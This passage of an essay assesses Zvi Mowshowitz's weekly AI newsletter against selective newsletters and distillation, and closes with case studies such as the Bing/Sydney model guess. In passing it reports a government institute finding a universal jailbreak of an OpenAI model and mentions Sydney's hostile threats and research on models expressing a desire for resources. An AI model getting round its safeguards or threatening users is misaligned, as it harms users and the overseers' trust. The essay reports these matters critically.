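In the same Thanksgiving message, Mowshowitz gave thanks that people now trusted him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in, though he didn't say how much. A week later, in #197, he wrote that he is a recommender for Lightcone Commons, which he suggests to people who have a lot of money to give but are too busy to choose where. He thinks it's best for donors to take the time to decide for themselves.

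The role shows that some people with money respect his judgement, but it doesn't measure what the weekly posts have changed. Donors may trust him because of his standalone posts, his private advice or years of personal acquaintance, and a handful of them could account for a very large sum. His consulting rate is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how many people pay it. Mowshowitz asks $1,000 an hour with a two-hour minimum, or half that for non-commercial projects he considers clearly beneficial.

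Evidence of Mowshowitz's influence would have to connect a particular post with a particular decision, such as a company correcting a safety report after he found a mistake in it, or a congressional aide changing a bill because of something he wrote. Grant-making could also distort the other evidence about his audience, because people who hope for money from a fund he advises have a reason to read him and praise him publicly whether or not he changes their minds.

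## Exhaustive coverage and fast comment compared with selection and distillation

A reader with half an hour a day to read about AI has alternatives to Mowshowitz's posts. Other newsletters choose a few items and cover them at greater length, and some writers skip the week's news and explain research that nobody has explained well yet. These take less time to read, but the reader depends more on someone else's choice of subject.

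### Newsletters that choose

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes Import AI, a roughly weekly newsletter about AI research. The title of *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), from 10 August, lists three subjects: policy ideas for dealing with recursive self-improvement, a benchmark called PostTrainBench+, and how trust and transparency affect AI racing. The 23 policy ideas come from the think tank IFP. Clark thinks they would give governments, especially the American one, more options.

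A later issue, *Import AI 482*, opens with AscendGYM, a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China. It is meant to make it easier for AI to write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. Kernels are the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip. Clark says the tool matters because export controls limit which chips Chinese organisations can buy, so they have more to gain from improving the ones they can get. He thinks the benchmark will help China use AI to build better AI.

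Transformer publishes articles on single subjects as well as a weekly newsletter. Its article *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) discusses tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The article concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe to release. Mowshowitz can report the same facts, but a reader skimming thirty or more sections could easily miss them.

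The Center for AI Safety publishes the AI Safety Newsletter, the other weekly on peterhartree's list. The centre also takes part in the debates its newsletter covers. In #197, for example, Mowshowitz attacked the centre's paper on removing AI systems' grounds for rights. Clark is in a similar position whenever Anthropic is in the news. Mowshowitz has no employer to defend, but his readers don't know who his main funders are.

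### The case for distillation

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) is the best-known argument for distillation. It compares learning a field to climbing a mountain that each generation of researchers makes taller. Olah and Carter think much of the climb is unnecessary, because good tutorials and textbooks could provide stairs. A field that leaves its ideas badly explained builds up a debt, in the form of extra work for everyone who arrives later.

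They support this with arithmetic about a group of N researchers who all want to understand each other. Each person puts effort *a* into writing one explanation and effort *b* into understanding each of roughly N others, for a total of *a* + *b*N. In a large group, most of that effort goes into understanding others, so putting more into explaining is worthwhile if it makes understanding easier. The same holds for one writer with many readers. Olah's blog posts average more than 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save about 28 hours in total, which the essay rounds to 30.

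Olah and Carter argue, however, that distilling an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, since a good explanation often transforms the idea. They don't think one person could solve the problem by writing a textbook, because nobody has the energy to polish every idea from scratch.

*Call For Distillers* (Wentworth, 2022) applied the argument to AI alignment. John Wentworth, who works on the mathematics of alignment, had needed about two months to turn a rough result into a post, and still wasn't satisfied with the explanation. He proposed two jobs. An independent distiller would explain published work, as Rob Miles does in his YouTube videos. An adjunct distiller would work directly with a researcher or small team and regularly write up their thinking, which would save them time and might help the research. Both would need to invent examples and find the intuitive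 story behind a mathematical argument.

One reader of the essay questioned whether distillation was separate from research, since a person trying to explain a result may discover that it is wrong. Another looked back on the wave of distillation projects that followed the essay and found some of them great but many mediocre. People had often written them to learn the subject, before they were good at explaining it.

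### How far the argument applies to news

Both essays are about ideas that stay useful for years, so spending two months explaining them can be worthwhile. If Mowshowitz had spent two months writing about the PHP flaws, his advice would have arrived long after the attacks.

News is also difficult in a different way, because the work is finding an item, checking it and deciding whether it matters. In #197, Mowshowitz relays reports that Jensen Huang mostly told Congress he did not know or recall things. Anyone can understand that, so inventing a good example wouldn't help.

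But the case for distillation is much stronger for subjects the weekly posts return to for months, such as recursive self-improvement and handoverism. The unexplained abbreviations in recent openings are a small research debt. Each newcomer has to look up ONCD because Mowshowitz didn't spell it out. He does have one of the skills Wentworth wanted in an adjunct distiller, the ability to write decent things quickly and often without too much perfectionism.

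Distilled writing also stays useful longer than weekly news coverage. *Research Debt* was five years old when Wentworth recommended it, and its argument still held. Five years from now, hardly anyone will need to know what a Claude subscription cost in November 2026. Old weekly posts are useful mainly as dated records of what people believed before they knew the answer. The entries in the table are rough.

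| Form | Coverage | Delay | Reading time | Lasting value | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz's weekly post | Often 30 or more sections | Usually days | An hour or more | Mostly as a record | Mostly in the commentary |
| Import AI | A few items | About weekly | Shorter | Depends on the research chosen | Clark's view of what the research means |
| A Transformer article | One subject | Soon after the event | Minutes | Until the policy question is settled | An argument about the news |
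| Distillation | One idea or result | Months or years | As long as the idea needs | Often years | New examples and framing |

### Whose time a long post saves

The case for aggregation uses the same arithmetic as the case for distillation. As an invented example, suppose finding the week's important AI news takes 20 hours and 5,000 people want it. They would spend 100,000 hours searching separately. If one writer searches and each reader spends an hour and a half on the result, the total is 7,520 hours. The real saving would be far smaller, because most people would not search for 20 hours and would just know less.

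But the arithmetic is also an argument against a long post. If the writer spent five more hours cutting it to half an hour's reading, the total would drop to 2,525 hours, saving readers almost 5,000. A writer who skips this step makes every reader repeat some of the selection.

One LessWrong commenter made the complaint as a joke while comparing the length of posts there and on Hacker News. The commenter found that ten leading LessWrong posts from the previous day averaged about 2,600 words, and cursed Mowshowitz in parentheses beside the figure.

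Mowshowitz's answer has always been that readers should skip parts. That is reasonable if readers want different things, because a half-hour version for security staff would leave out most of what an economist needs. He could write several short versions, but five would take 25 extra hours on the invented figures. He doesn't have that time, since he writes in #197 that he has had to go back to "the full seven-day schedule" after a vacation and is still behind. Somebody else could make the short versions, and readers would probably gain a lot from them.

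### Speed and error

Commentary is most useful while people can still act on it. A company choosing a model this week can't wait for a careful comparison next spring, and a legislator needs criticism of a bill before the vote. But a quick verdict is more likely to be wrong than a slower one.

Mowshowitz accepted the risk in his first issue, where he hoped to make clear how confident he was in claims he didn't have room to defend. Stating his confidence helps if readers remember it along with the claim. Separating advice from explanation also helps, since he can tell people to install a security update before anyone understands the whole attack.

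### Time for original work

The weekly post also takes time Mowshowitz could spend on original analysis. He might reply that the weekly work supplies the subjects for his standalone posts, and it clearly does. The opening of #197 links six of them in bold. One is about charity and another is a monthly roundup of other news. The other four respond to AI companies: a new OpenAI model, Amodei's essay on legislation, OpenAI's figures on how well its base models predict text, and its decision to let some outside evaluators work inside the company.

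So what he writes about at length often depends on the news. In *AI #162* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he welcomed a quiet spell in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War and hoped he wouldn't have to write another full post about it, which implies that new developments could oblige him to.

Handoverism is a better example of weekly coverage leading to an original argument. In his weekly reading, Mowshowitz had seen many people say that they, like him, didn't want to hand the future to AI. But they still had no good plan for what to do with a superintelligence, even one that did what people wanted, so he concluded that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

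Mowshowitz would keep some original technical ideas to himself even if he had more time to write. In *AI #1*, he wrote that he thought he knew some fairly easy ways to make chatbots invent fewer facts, but he refused to describe them. He reasoned that describing them would speed up AI and increase the danger if he was right, and wouldn't be useful if he was wrong.

### What AI summaries could replace

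A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *Call For Distillers* asked when language models would be able to distill. They were not yet reliable for news in early 2023. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz cited a test in which 7 of 15 answers from Bing's chatbot about major news stories contained inaccurate information. Three years later he was getting fairly complete accounts of a court case from GPT-5.4. Readers can also ask a model for the week's AI news at any length, which removes much of the advantage of a human who gathers links.

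His judgement is harder to replace, although models can give opinions. After a year of weekly posts, a reader knows what alarms Mowshowitz and which companies he tends to criticise, and can allow for that when reading him. A model's opinion may change with a new version or a differently worded question. He would also find it hard to hand the gathering to a model and keep only the judgement, because he works out much of what he thinks while writing up the items.

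### Three tests of fast commentary

Before *AI #1*, Microsoft had said only that the new Bing ran on a "next-generation OpenAI large language model" more powerful than ChatGPT. Gwern guessed that it was a hurried version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He also guessed that Microsoft had fine-tuned the model on sample conversations and skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of replies steer the training. In Gwern's view, results from live web searches then made its behaviour stranger. Mowshowitz reproduced more than 2,000 words of this explanation, mentioned others, and put "the bulk of the probability" on Gwern's.

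Three weeks later, Microsoft confirmed which model Bing used. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the last five weeks had already tried an early version of it, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4*. Two days later, *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reported that the wait for access had almost disappeared. Mowshowitz's readers had therefore heard which model it likely was while Microsoft was still limiting access.

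Mowshowitz had wanted to know why the chatbot behaved so badly, but Mehdi's statement did not explain it. Gwern came to think that OpenAI had supplied a copy of GPT-4 from partway through its training. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out a version that needed more training, which supports the part about haste. The evidence on RLHF conflicts. The New Yorker, drawing heavily on Microsoft's account, described the company using RLHF on its version of GPT-4, but Gwern suspected that it did so only after the trouble with Sydney.

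The guess was Gwern's, so Mowshowitz deserves credit only for recognising that it was good. The programmer Simon Willison had also recognised it about two days earlier in *19th February 2023* (2023), a single paragraph with a link and one quotation. Readers who wanted only the main idea could get it sooner from Willison, and in under a minute.

The longer version added some corrections. Gwern had suggested that research by Anthropic might explain Sydney's hostility, and Mowshowitz pointed out that the models in that research expressed a greater desire for things like resources, which is very different from pursuing them. He also quoted Wentworth's warning that a chatbot's threat doesn't show that it is planning anything. The long quotation also became a useful record, because Gwern later edited the original comment to say that the guess had been right, and the copy in *AI #1* shows how it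 read before Microsoft confirmed anything.

Mowshowitz was less accurate about the pace of progress. In an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2024 and released that April, he said useful AI products had "stalled out unexpectedly" compared with what he would have predicted at the time of *AI #4*, when GPT-4 came out. Many developers had matched the older GPT-3.5 but could not match GPT-4. But in programming, AI had helped more and caused fewer problems than he expected. He gave no figures for his earlier forecast, so it is hard to say how large either error was.

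He also told 80,000 Hours that a year without a better model was a very short time, and that OpenAI might be holding back a successor. That caution has proved more accurate than the talk of a stall. By #197 he was warning readers that AI would keep gaining capabilities they hadn't considered, and that some of the consequences might be terrifying.

Mowshowitz put off most of his commentary on the cryptography news in the same issue. He had the joint statements and a remark from Cloudflare's chief executive that there were worse things than cracking RSA 2048, a widely used form of encryption, but he only advised upgrading. This looks sensible, because the advice didn't depend on knowing exactly what the companies had found. He showed less restraint with the Center for AI Safety's paper, which he condemned a week before he planned to cover it.

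These three cases don't amount to a track record. One is another person's guess, only partly confirmed, one is a miss that he reported himself, and in the third he mostly declined to comment. They are also memorable cases out of many thousands of items. Even three clear successes would prove little, since a commentator who was right half the time would have a one in eight chance of getting all three right. To test his record fairly, someone would need to take a random sample of his dated claims, record how confident he was in each, and compare the results with what slower writers said about the same events.
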